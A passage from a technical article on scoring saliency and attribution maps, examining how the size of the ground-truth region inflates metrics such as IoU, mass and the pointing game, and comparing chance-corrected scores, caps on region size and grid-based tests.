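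Some Attention-IoU comparisons avoid the problem of region size. One experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the link between bird type and background in the training images became stronger, the average Attention-IoU between the map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-classified group of images fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The test images and outlines stayed the same, so the size of the birds can't explain the decline.

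Comparing the score for the bird with the score for the background would be more likely to mislead. If a bird fills 20% of the image, a uniform map has an Attention-IoU of 0.50 with the bird and 0.94 with the background. A reader might conclude from these scores that the network relies mainly on the background, although the map gives every pixel the same weight.

### L1 distance

L1 distance, divided here by the number of elements, is the average absolute difference between a map with values from 0 to 1 and the true mask. Lower is better. The distance can still depend on coverage. A blank map is wrong only inside the region, so its distance is $p$, and a map of ones is wrong only outside, so its distance is $1 - p$. A noise map gets 0.5 at any coverage.

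When the region fills a tenth of the input, a blank, all-zero map has an L1 distance of 0.10, which looks very good. A map with 0.6 on every region element and 0.3 on every background element ranks all of them correctly, but its distance is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.31$, about three times as large. At a coverage of 0.9, a trivial map of all ones has a distance of 0.10. L1 distance mostly measures how closely the map's values resemble a mask of ones and zeros, which attribution methods aren't designed to produce.

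### The scores side by side

The final table compares the scores on the same maps. In the columns for an uninformative map, the map is blank for L1 distance, a random ranking for scores that depend on order, and uniform for the rest. The partial map highlights 20% of the input, all inside a region that covers 90%, and is zero elsewhere. The reversed map is 1 on the background and 0 on the region. All values assume an input with many elements.

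At high coverage, the pointing game and mass give the partial map a perfect score, but that score is only 0.10 above chance. AUROC and the difference in averages also score it above chance, and their chance levels don't change with coverage. Cosine similarity and Attention-IoU score it far below a uniform map. Top-L IoU and rank accuracy give the partial map nearly the same score as the uninformative map, or even the reversed one.

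| Score | Uninformative, $p = 0.1$ | Uninformative, $p = 0.9$ | Partial map, $p = 0.9$ | Reversed map, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-L IoU | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Pointing game, random point | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pointing game, centre of image (square box) | 0.21 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0 |
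| Difference in averages | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Average precision, background as target | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Attention-IoU | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0 |
| L1 distance (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

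## Correcting a score for the size of the region

Most of the scores in the last table are higher for an uninformative map on a large region than on a small one. If we know the value expected by chance, we can rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect map stays at 1. This makes results easier to compare across region sizes, but it can't add information that was missing from the original score.

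### The chance-corrected hit rate

Under top-L binarisation, a random map has an expected hit rate of exactly $p$, and a perfect map has a hit rate of 1. The chance-corrected hit rate is the fraction of that distance that a map covers:

$$h_c = \frac{h - p}{1 - p} = 1 - \frac{1 - h}{1 - p}.$$

The second form uses misses, the kept elements that lie outside the region. Misses make up a share $1 - h$ of the map's kept elements and, on average, $1 - p$ of a random map's. A corrected score of 0.5 therefore means that the map has half as many misses as a random map has on average. On the 10 by 10 grid with a 90-cell region, a random map has nine misses on average.

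| Map | Misses | IoU | Corrected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Very good | 2 | 0.957 | 0.78 |
| Random, on average | 9 | 0.818 | 0 |
| Worst possible | 10 | 0.800 | −0.11 |

The very good map and the random one differed by only 0.14 in IoU, and now differ by 0.78.

Three well-known statistics equal $h_c$ when the mask and the region have the same size. A fraction $hp$ of the input's elements then lies in both, $(1-h)p$ in the mask only, $(1-h)p$ in the region only, and $1 - 2p + hp$ in neither.

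Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. The mask and the region agree on a share $1 - 2p(1-h)$ of the elements, and two random sets of this size would agree on $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$. Therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{2p(1-p) - 2p(1-h)}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{h-p}{1-p}.$$

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, here the mask and the region. Their covariance is $hp - p^2$, and each has variance $p(1-p)$, so the correlation is $p(h-p)/(p(1-p))$, which again equals $h_c$.

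The third statistic is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of the background that the mask wrongly includes. Recall is $h$ and the false-positive rate is $(1-h)p/(1-p)$, so

$$h - \frac{(1-h)p}{1-p} = \frac{h-p}{1-p}.$$

Reporting all three statistics under top-L binarisation therefore gives the same number three times. With a free threshold, the mask and the region are usually not the same size, so the three statistics can differ.

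### Its floor and its noise

The corrected score doesn't run down to −1 at most coverages. When the region fills more than half the input, the worst map keeps all $N - L$ background elements, so its share of misses is $(1-p)/p$. Dividing by the chance share, $1-p$, gives $1/p$, and the floor is

$$1 - \frac{1}{p} = -\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A map that ranks the background first gets a corrected score of −1 at a coverage of 0.5, −0.25 at 0.8 and −0.11 at 0.9. On a large region, such a map therefore scores almost the same as a random map, even after correction. On the grid, a third of random maps get exactly −0.11.

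A random map's corrected score has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ at every coverage, which is 0.10 for 100 cells, but the gap between possible scores depends on coverage. Replacing one miss with a hit raises the score by $N/(L(N-L))$, which is 0.04 when the region has 50 of the 100 cells, 0.11 when it has 90 and 0.51 when it has 98. With 98 cells, the only possible scores are −0.02, 0.49 and 1. If an annotator then swaps the labels of one background cell and one region cell, a map that matches the true region exactly scores 0.49 instead of 1.

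Very small regions have the same problem, because the step depends on both $L$ and $N - L$. When the region fills the whole input, the formula gives 0/0, so the image can't be scored. Authors should state how many images they dropped for this reason.

### Correcting IoU itself

Statisticians have long corrected other measures in the same way, by subtracting the expected value and dividing by the maximum minus the expected value. *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (2026) gives as examples Cohen's kappa and the adjusted Rand index, which compares two clusterings of the same objects. Similar work exists on IoU under its older name, the Jaccard index.

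Ecologists use the Jaccard index to compare the places where two species live. Two birds that each live on nine islands out of ten share most of their islands even if neither affects the other, and large regions in saliency scoring have the same problem. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that the expected index is exactly $sp/(s + p - sp)$ when each species occupies each place independently, with probabilities $s$ and $p$. Each place with at least one of the species has the same probability of having both, so the expected ratio doesn't depend on the number of such places. The earlier chance formula was only approximate because it fixed the sizes of the two sets.

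Chung and colleagues subtract the expected value without rescaling, so a perfect match between two species that each have an occupancy of 0.9 scores only 0.18. *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) compares the top $k$ items of two rankings of $n$ items and approximates the expected index by $k/(2n-k)$. With $k = L$ and $n = N$, this equals the $p/(2-p)$ for top-L IoU.

Rescaling top-L IoU with this expected value gives

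$$\frac{\text{IoU} - \frac{p}{2-p}}{1 - \frac{p}{2-p}} = \frac{h_c}{2 - h}.$$

The very good map scores 0.76. A random map now scores about 0 and a perfect map scores 1 at any coverage, but scores in between still depend on the region's size. A map with half the misses of a random one gets a corrected IoU of 0.34 at a coverage of 0.1 and 0.48 at a coverage of 0.9.

This happens because IoU is a nonlinear function of the hit rate. Any score that is linear in $h$ at a given coverage becomes $h_c$ after correction, which is why kappa agrees with $h_c even though it starts from a different quantity. Similarly, for clusterings, *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) notes that the Rand and Dice indices lead to the same adjusted index. For saliency maps, it is therefore better to correct the hit rate than IoU.

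In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, Kawasaki (2026) asked ten language models to choose the words people in a given country use for a concept, and scored each set of chosen words with a corrected Jaccard index. With the uncorrected index, the scores of eight models correlated significantly with the chance baseline. After correction, the scores of three did, and one of the ten correlations changed sign. Researchers can run the same check on saliency maps by plotting the corrected scores against coverage.

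Kawasaki also replaced negative scores with zero, which partly undoes the correction. The baseline guessed by always choosing the first few options of a shuffled list, but it averaged 0.137 instead of about 0. That isn't negligible compared with the ten models' averages, which ranged from 0.210 to 0.346.

The same effect appears in a small example with two correct words among eight options and two random guesses. The average corrected score is 0.13 if negative values are set to zero and 0.04 if they are kept. The second average is above zero because the formula slightly underestimates the expected index for such small sets. On the 100-cell grid, setting negative values to zero would raise a random map's average corrected hit rate from 0 to 0.04. Researchers should therefore keep negative values when averaging.

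### Scoring the background instead

Another remedy keeps IoU and changes the target. If we compare the elements that the mask leaves out with the elements outside the region, the true negatives (TN) take the place of the true positives, while the false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) still count as errors:

$$\text{background IoU} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP + FN}.$$

On the grid, the very good map leaves out ten cells, and eight of them are background. Its background IoU is therefore 8/12 = 0.67. A typical random map scores 1/19 = 0.05, and the worst map scores 0. The chance level under top-L is about $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which falls as the region grows.

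Using the background IoU moves the problem to small regions, where a random map scores 0.82 at a coverage of 0.1. Averaging the ordinary IoU and the background IoU reduces the variation, but a random map still scores between 0.33 and 0.50 depending on coverage. The corrected hit rate has the same value whether the region or the background is the target. Each region element that the mask leaves out matches one background element that it wrongly keeps, so the number of errors is the same for both targets, as is the number expected by chance.

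Papers that use background IoU need to give its formula, because metric names are unreliable. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known cell segmentation challenge that defined "precision" with the formula for IoU, and later papers copied the name.

A map that correctly highlights only part of a large region still does poorly on both scores. The earlier map with 20 correct cells and 80 zeros leaves out 1.25 background cells on average, compared with one for a random map. Every cell it highlights is correct, but its background IoU is about 0.07 and its corrected hit rate is 0.03.

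Mass, the share of the total score inside the region, suits this map better. Its chance level is $p$, so the corrected mass is $(\text{mass} - p)/(1 - p)$, and the map with 20 correct cells gets 1. But when the region covers most of the input, even a score of 1 on a single image is weak evidence. If someone chose the 20 cells at random, all of them would fall in the region about 10% of the time.

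### Dividing by chance

Some papers instead divide a score by its chance level. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, for example, divides mass by coverage and calls the result "lift". Neither the hit rate nor the mass can exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed $1/p$ at coverage $p$, which is 10 at a coverage of 0.1 and 1.11 at 0.9. A ratio of 1.1 is therefore nearly perfect on the large region but barely better than chance on the small one.

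Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, report both the mass and the mass divided by coverage. They compared versions of LRP with each other and with other methods, and gave the score of a uniform map as a baseline. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the uniform map had a mass of 0.547. This is well above the 35.8% of a photograph that a single object fills on average, probably because they cropped the photographs to squares and some have several boxes.

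The nine methods had masses between 0.632 and 0.714 on these photographs. Dividing by coverage changed their order, and Guided Backprop fell from second place to sixth. The ratio gives small boxes much more influence on the average across images. If a method puts its entire score inside the region on two images with coverages of 0.1 and 0.9, its ratios are 10 and 1.11, and the first image accounts for 90% of their sum. Kohlbrenner and colleagues intended the extra emphasis on small objects, which they consider harder to locate.

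They also give the masses separately for boxes that cover at most a quarter or half of the image. The last two columns come from these averages, so they are approximate.

| ImageNet boxes included | Uniform map | Best method | Ratio | Corrected mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% of the image | 0.128 | 0.397 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| Up to 50% | 0.260 | 0.534 | 2.1 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.547 | 0.714 | 1.3 | 0.37 |

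As larger boxes enter the average, the mass rises and the ratio falls, while the corrected mass stays within a narrow range. A reader using the uncorrected mass would conclude that the method does much better on large objects, and a reader using the ratio would conclude the opposite. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe that all methods approach a perfect mass once boxes cover more than half the image. Since a uniform map does too, this result is little evidence of the methods' quality.

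### Comparing the inside with the outside

A different ratio avoids the limit of $1/p$. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, divide the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. If $M$ is the mass, this outside-inside ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{(1-M)/(1-p)}{M/p}.$$

The ratio is 1 for a uniform map and 0 for a map entirely inside the box, and it increases without limit as more of the score falls outside the box. This range is the same at every coverage below 1.

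Bach and colleagues used the ratio to measure how much classifiers rely on the surroundings of an object. On PASCAL photographs, they compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local features of the whole image. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are useful clues. Bach and colleagues warn that boxes make the ratio inexact because, for example, a box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

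The same idea has several other forms. To compare brain areas of different sizes in scans of Alzheimer's patients, Böhle et al. (2019) use size-corrected measures such as "relevance density". Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Evaluate Performance of Multi-modal Semantic Localization*, match written descriptions to places in satellite images. They turn the ratio upside down, so that higher is better, and compress it to a range from 0 to 1:

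$$R = 1 - e^{-0.694/\mu}.$$

The constant is close to $\ln 2$, so a uniform map gets 0.50. A map with twice the density inside the boxes as outside gets 0.75, and one with ten times the density gets 0.999. One model trained on four different datasets had average scores from 0.58 to 0.69. The lowest average corresponds to a density inside the boxes only about 1.3 times the density outside.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) takes the base-2 logarithm of the inside-outside ratio, so a uniform map scores 0 and each extra unit doubles the ratio. To prevent infinite values, the paper first mixes 1% of a uniform map into each saliency map. The maximum score is then $\log_2(1 + 100/p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the breast that the lesion covers. This is 12.9 for a lesion that covers 1.3% of the breast, 10.0 for one that covers 10% and 6.8 for one that covers 90%. Because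 this maximum still rises as lesions shrink, the paper also adjusts for lesion area in a regression.

Jaheen's results show that correcting for chance doesn't make two groups of images equally difficult. The study scored maps on 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the lesion in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of views of other breasts. Chance can't explain this gap, since a random point would have hit the lesion slightly more often in the dense breasts. Maps of dense breasts scored 0.86 lower on the logarithmic score, but the gap shrank to 0.15 after adjustment for the type of lesion and other differences between the cases. Dense breasts more often had clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which scored 1.81 lower than solid lumps.

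Ratios and corrected scores can also lead to different comparisons between maps. Suppose one map has a mass of 0.55 at a coverage of 0.1 and another has 0.95 at 0.9. Both have a corrected mass of 0.5, because both assign the background half the mass that a uniform map would. But the density inside the region is 11 times the density outside for the first map and only 2.1 times for the second. The corrected mass measures how far the background's share falls relative to a uniform map, while the ratio measures how strongly the region stands out.

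### Plotting the score against the region's size

For their tests with artefacts planted in bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues show chance in the plot rather than subtracting it or dividing by it. They trained 100 networks, each on a pair of easily confused species with one of five artefacts: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the networks that passed 95% accuracy, they measured the share of absolute attribution inside the marked region.

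The horizontal axis of their plot is the region's share of the image, and the vertical axis is its share of the attribution. A horizontal line at 1 marks the ideal result, since these networks had almost nothing outside the region to use. A diagonal marks random maps, for which the two shares are equal. The corrected mass is a point's height above the diagonal divided by the vertical distance from the diagonal to the top line at that position.

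The best of the five methods was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution when it is added to different combinations of other features. SHAP put 69% of its attribution inside regions that averaged 40% of the image. A uniform map would have put 40% there, so SHAP achieved (0.69 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.48 of the possible improvement over a uniform map. Its ratio to chance was 0.69/0.40 = 1.7, out of a possible 2.5. No method consistently put nearly all of its attribution inside the regions, and SHAP's results depended strongly on the type of artefact.

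The plot also separates photographs that contain the watermark from those that don't. Methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, although both are equally informative about the label. The region is the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

Two of their further tests hold the region fixed, so they need no correction. In one, they followed the attribution during training, as rising accuracy forced each network to rely more on the artefact. In the other, they trained groups of five networks with the same artefact in the same region but varied how visible it was, for example by changing the size of the watermark's text. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent rise in both tests.

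For the articles in the beer reviews, the corrected mass is only 0.008, because they received 8.6% of the attention and made up 7.9% of the words. Zhou and colleagues later averaged 11 training runs and found that articles received 10.3% of the attention, which raises the corrected mass to just 0.03.

### Measuring the chance level

All these corrections assume that an uninformative map is uniform or that every element is equally likely to rank highly. But real maps are smoother than noise, and often brighter in the centre. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) makes the general point that the expected value in a corrected index depends on the model of randomness used to compute it, so anyone correcting a saliency score has to decide what kind of map counts as uninformative.

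Smoothness doesn't change the expected hit rate, which is $p$ for a mask of any shape as long as every element is equally likely to be in it. But smoothness can raise the average IoU, as in the earlier example with two halves of an image, and it makes the score of a single map vary much more by chance. A random map's corrected hit rate has a standard deviation of 0.004 with 50,176 independent pixels and 0.14 with 49 independent cells. A corrected score of 0.05 is therefore strong evidence that a map with independent pixels is better than random, but very weak evidence for a Grad-CAM map enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid.

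Centring changes the expected hit rate. Suppose a region covers 64% of a photograph, and a method's maps are typically bright in the middle, so even maps from other photographs typically have a hit rate of 0.75 on the region. If the photograph's own map has a hit rate of 0.80, correcting for area gives (0.80 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.44, while correcting for the measured chance level of 0.75 gives (0.80 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.20.

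Processing can also change the region's size. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* converts each outline of the heart chamber to a 7 by 7 grid and counts a cell as part of the region if more than 20% of it lies inside the outline. A square region three cells wide that starts halfway through a cell in both directions has the area of nine cells but overlaps 16. All 16 pass the 20% threshold, so the region's coverage rises from 0.18 to 0.33.

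The paper therefore recommends measuring the chance score instead of calculating it from the outline's area. Its procedure generates random maps for each case, scores them with the same threshold and code as the real maps, and averages the results. The paper attributes the difference between this average and the area ratio to the spatial structure of the maps. Its score is the share of the mask inside the chamber. Structure affects the average of such a score only if some cells are more likely to be selected than others, so the conversion to a grid may explain much of the difference.

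*READ* (2026), which evaluates attribution maps for video on 300 clips, scores random and centred control maps alongside the real ones. When the mask keeps 25% of each clip, the random maps have a pointing score of 0.44, a mass of 0.49 and an IoU of 0.19. The first two values suggest that the boxes fill nearly half the frame, and for that coverage the chance formula predicts an IoU between 0.19 and 0.20. The formula works well here, but a reader needs the random maps' scores to estimate the coverage and apply it.

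Eye-movement research offers a way to correct for centring. People look near the middle of almost any picture, so a map of the centre predicts their gaze fairly well without using the picture's content. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) cancels out this shared habit by comparing where people looked in one image with where they looked in others. It also reports each model's margin over a map with a blurred spot in the centre.

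The same idea works for attribution maps. For each image, a researcher can take the same method's maps for other images, score them against this image's region, and use the average score as the chance level. These maps keep the method's usual smoothness and centring but contain no information about this image. They must go through the same resizing, treatment of negative scores, top-L cut and tie-breaking as the real map. The distribution of their scores also shows how often an unrelated map would score as high as the real one.

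If all the images show the same class, and its objects always appear in the same place, maps borrowed from other images will score well because they share that typical location. Their score is a suitable chance baseline for testing whether a map responds to the particular image, but it is too strict for testing whether a method has found the right part of the body.

A randomised network can also serve as a baseline. Jaheen replaced all the learned weights with random ones and computed the maps again, which preserves the effects of the network's grid and layers. The difference between dense and other breasts disappeared in these maps. But a randomised network still receives the image, so its maps can follow edges and bright spots. To test how far the image alone could explain the results, Jaheen also scored a map that marks small spots brighter than their surroundings. This map also scored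 lower in dense breasts, by 0.44, about half of Grad-CAM's unadjusted gap.

### What an average hides

Even a correct chance level doesn't help if it enters the calculation too late. Suppose a dataset has equally many images with a coverage of 0.1 and with a coverage of 0.9. One method has a corrected hit rate of 0.5 on the small regions and 0 on the large ones, and another method has the reverse. Their values on each half are:

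| Region | Corrected hit rate | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| $p = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The first method has a mean IoU of (0.38 + 0.82)/2 = 0.60, and the second has (0.05 + 0.90)/2 = 0.48. Both are equally far above chance on half the images and at chance on the other half, yet the second looks much worse. The order depends on which score the researcher averages:

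| Average over all images | Skilled on small regions | Skilled on large regions | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Background IoU | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Hit rate divided by coverage | 3.25 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Hit rate, corrected after averaging | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hit rate, corrected for each image | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Correcting after averaging uses the mean hit rate and the mean coverage of 0.5, which gives (0.725 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.45 for the first method and (0.525 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.05 for the second. The result is a weighted average of the images' corrected scores in which each image has weight $1 - p$, so a small region counts nine times as much as a large one. Correcting each image first gives both halves equal weight. The corrected masses for Kohlbrenner and colleagues' photographs above also overweight images with small regions, because they were calculated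 from averages alone.

Equal weights are less suitable when some images have only a few background elements, because a single annotation error can then change an image's score by half the scale. A researcher can set a maximum coverage of the ground-truth region in advance and report how many images exceed it.

The corrected average of 0.25 still doesn't show that each method works on only half the dataset. Reporting the corrected score separately for several ranges of coverage, such as below 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75% and above 75%, would show this. The ranges shouldn't overlap. Kohlbrenner and colleagues grouped boxes into those up to 25%, those up to 50% and those of any size, so every group includes the smallest boxes and none isolates the result for large regions.

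## Choosing or building test inputs with small regions

A researcher can also keep the score and change the test inputs so that the ground-truth region fills only a small part of each one. The simplest way is to drop images with large objects. Another is to build new inputs in which the target takes up a known share of the input. Both lower the chance level but also change what the test measures.

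### A cap of one third

Schulz and colleagues kept only images whose box covers at most 33% of the image, which left 11,849 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On any of these, a random map has an expected hit rate of at most 0.33, which corresponds to an IoU of at most about $0.33/(2 - 0.33) = 0.20$. A map that ranks the background first scores zero, since no region fills more than half the image.

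| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck, fitted to each image | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| LRP, better of two versions | – | 0.441 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Random maps | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Schulz and colleagues' own method, the information bottleneck, beat the best existing method by 0.152 on both networks. If the boxes had covered 90% of each image, every map would have had a hit rate between 0.89 and 1, so a lead that large would have been impossible. They chose their method's settings with the tile-removal test, so the lead doesn't come from tuning on the boxes.

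The random maps' score also shows that the average box covered about a sixth of the image. After correcting for chance, the hit rate on ResNet-50 is about 0.54 for the information bottleneck and 0.36 for Guided Grad-CAM.

Schulz and colleagues introduced the cap because a box can contain irrelevant areas, especially when the object isn't rectangular. The cap doesn't solve that problem, because the share of background in a tight box depends on the object's shape, not its size. A better reason for the cap is that it lowers the chance level.

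Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, copied the cap and the score. Their method, which learns to invert the network layer by layer, had a hit rate of 0.648 on VGG-19 and 0.662 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.518 and 0.541 for SmoothGrad, the next best method. They fitted their method on the 50,000 validation images, which include the test images, but didn't use the boxes for fitting.

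They didn't report a random baseline, and the cap alone can't replace one. On just over 5,000 images, SmoothGrad scored 0.541 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.439 when Schulz and colleagues tested the same network under the same cap. The images may have had larger boxes on average, or the software may have differed. On VGG-19, an older method called Deconvnet scored lowest, at 0.226. That is above chance if the boxes covered a sixth of the image on average, but below chance if they covered a quarter.

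### The "difficult" images of the pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), who introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, called it trivial for images with large dominant objects. They reported results for all images and for a "difficult" subset, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Without the second condition, a map that highlights any object at all would often score a hit.

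The table shows their results for the GoogLeNet network on 4,952 PASCAL photographs. The last two columns give the share of the possible improvement over always pointing at the centre.

| Method | All | Difficult | Improvement, all | Improvement, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
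| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1% | 72.3% | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Contrastive excitation backprop, the paper's own method, traces a class's score back through positive connections and subtracts a matching map for "not this class". Its lead over CAM grows from 4.3 percentage points on the whole set to 10.4 on the difficult images, so the difficult subset separates the methods more clearly. But relative to the centre baseline, all three methods do about as well on the difficult images as on the whole set, so their lower raw scores on the difficult images mostly reflect the lower baseline.

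Pointing at the centre still succeeds on 42.6% of the difficult images, although the target covers less than 25% of each. This is partly because subjects are often centred, and partly because Zhang, Lin and colleagues accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the region, to be fair to coarse maps. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, this margin enlarges a square box from 25% of the image to 40%.

Later papers kept the rule, including *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020). The rule discards most of the data. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) started from the first 500 PASCAL boxes, of which the benchmark excludes 43. Only 160 of the remaining 457 were in the difficult subset.

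The choice of subset can also change which method wins. *CAMERAS* (2021) compares its own method with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the network's output changes. In one comparison on PASCAL, RISE scores higher over the full set of images (86.9% against 86.2%) but lower on the difficult ones (75.1% against 76.2%).

### A cap of one half

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduces a method that weights each feature map in a layer by how much the network's confidence rises when it is given only the part of the image that the map highlights. The paper notes that the object often fills most of an ImageNet photograph, which makes such images unsuitable for measuring localisation. It therefore tests localisation on 500 images chosen at random from those where the target class has a single bounding box and the object covers at most half the frame.

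The score is the share of the saliency map's mass that falls inside the box. Score-CAM scored 63.7%, Grad-CAM 48.1% and RISE 36.3%. The paper gives no baseline, but a uniform map scored 26% on the ImageNet photographs used by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, where boxes covered up to half the image. If the 500 images were similar, all three methods were above chance, RISE by only about ten percentage points.

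A random map's expected score on an image right at each cap is:

| Cap on coverage | Used in | Hit rate or mass | Top-L IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | "Difficult" subset | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 33% | Schulz and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50% | *Score-CAM* | 0.50 | 0.33 |

### What a cap costs

The 33% cap on region size removed 76% of the ImageNet validation images, including almost all images of classes such as T-shirts and manhole covers. The results therefore no longer apply to close-up images, and a method that does well on the remaining photographs may do worse on the ones people want explained.

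A cap can also favour some methods over others. One cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid covers 2% of the image. If the object is that small, the map can't show its shape and will often spill over its edges. A method that scores individual pixels doesn't have this limit. The coarse grid matters much less on a close-up. A network may also rely more on the surroundings when the object is small, which makes the object's box a worse ground-truth region.

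The cut-off is arbitrary. Schulz and colleagues' rule drops an image with a coverage of 0.34 and keeps one with 0.32, although the two hardly differ. A capped test also still needs a random baseline, because even below the cap, a random map's expected hit rate rises by a factor of 16 between coverages of 0.02 and 0.33.

Reporting results by size band is better when large regions are part of the intended use, as with scene photographs, short texts or enlarged hearts on X-rays. It keeps all the inputs and shows whether the ranking of methods changes with region size. Each band needs its own random baseline, which Aksoy's groups of small, medium and large skin lesions lacked. Researchers can also set a high cap on region size to drop only the inputs with almost no background.

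### Outlines instead of boxes

Replacing a box with an outline can shrink the region a great deal without losing any images. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines. They set no cap on region size. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, but the outlined pixels covered only 18%. The shape of a single object would rarely explain such a large difference. They drew one box around all the outlined pixels, so in photographs with several separate objects, the box also contains everything between them.

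With the boxes, the pointing game hardly distinguished the methods. Eight of the 11 applicable methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three other networks. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the saliency mass inside the outlines for six of the methods. Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on those three networks, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

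They conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent lead came largely from the boxes. This is plausible, but they changed the metric as well as the region. A map can have its highest pixel on the object in every image and still have half of its total saliency elsewhere, whether the region is a box or an outline. Running the pointing game on the outlines would show how much of the change comes from the region alone.

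The two scores also differ on Grad-CAM's worst result, which was on the network EfficientViT-B2. Its pointing score of 0.55 is below the 0.61 that random points achieved, but its mass of 0.27 is above the 0.18 of a uniform map. Outlines don't help when the object itself fills the frame.

### The grid pointing game

Tiling several images into one makes the target region small even when the object fills its original image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid. For each class in the grid, they computed a saliency map and measured the share of its total positive saliency that fell on that class's tile, so the best possible score is 1. In a grid of $n$ by $n$ images, the target fills $1/n^2$ of the input, so a uniform map scores 0.11 on a 3 by 3 grid and 0.25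 on a 2 by 2 grid.

Every input now has the same coverage, which no cap on coverage can achieve. An object that fills 90% of a photograph fills 22.5% of a 2 by 2 grid. If we used top-L IoU on the same grids, a random map would score about 0.14 with four tiles and 0.06 with nine, and the lowest possible score would be zero.

The test also needs no boxes or outlines, because the marked region is the whole tile. If a network recognises a wolf by the snow around it, a map that highlights the snow in the wolf's tile is scored as correct. It would be scored as wrong if the marked region were a box around the wolf.

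Researchers still use the game. *DAVE* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. *DCBM* (2024) applies it to networks that classify images through visual concepts, and places each test image in a 2 by 2 grid with three images of other classes. The paper describes 0.25 as a lower bound, but 0.25 is the chance level, and a map that highlights only the wrong tiles scores zero. One of its datasets contains only birds, so a concept such as a beak could appear in all four tiles, and a correct map for that concept would highlight all of them.

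### What tiling changes about the task

In a grid, a classifier trained on photographs of one main subject has to process four or nine unrelated pictures at once, with sharp seams between them, so it may behave differently than it does on the photographs people want to explain. The test is also easier in one respect, because a map only has to highlight the right picture, not the right part of it. A map that highlights an empty corner of the correct picture still gets a full score.

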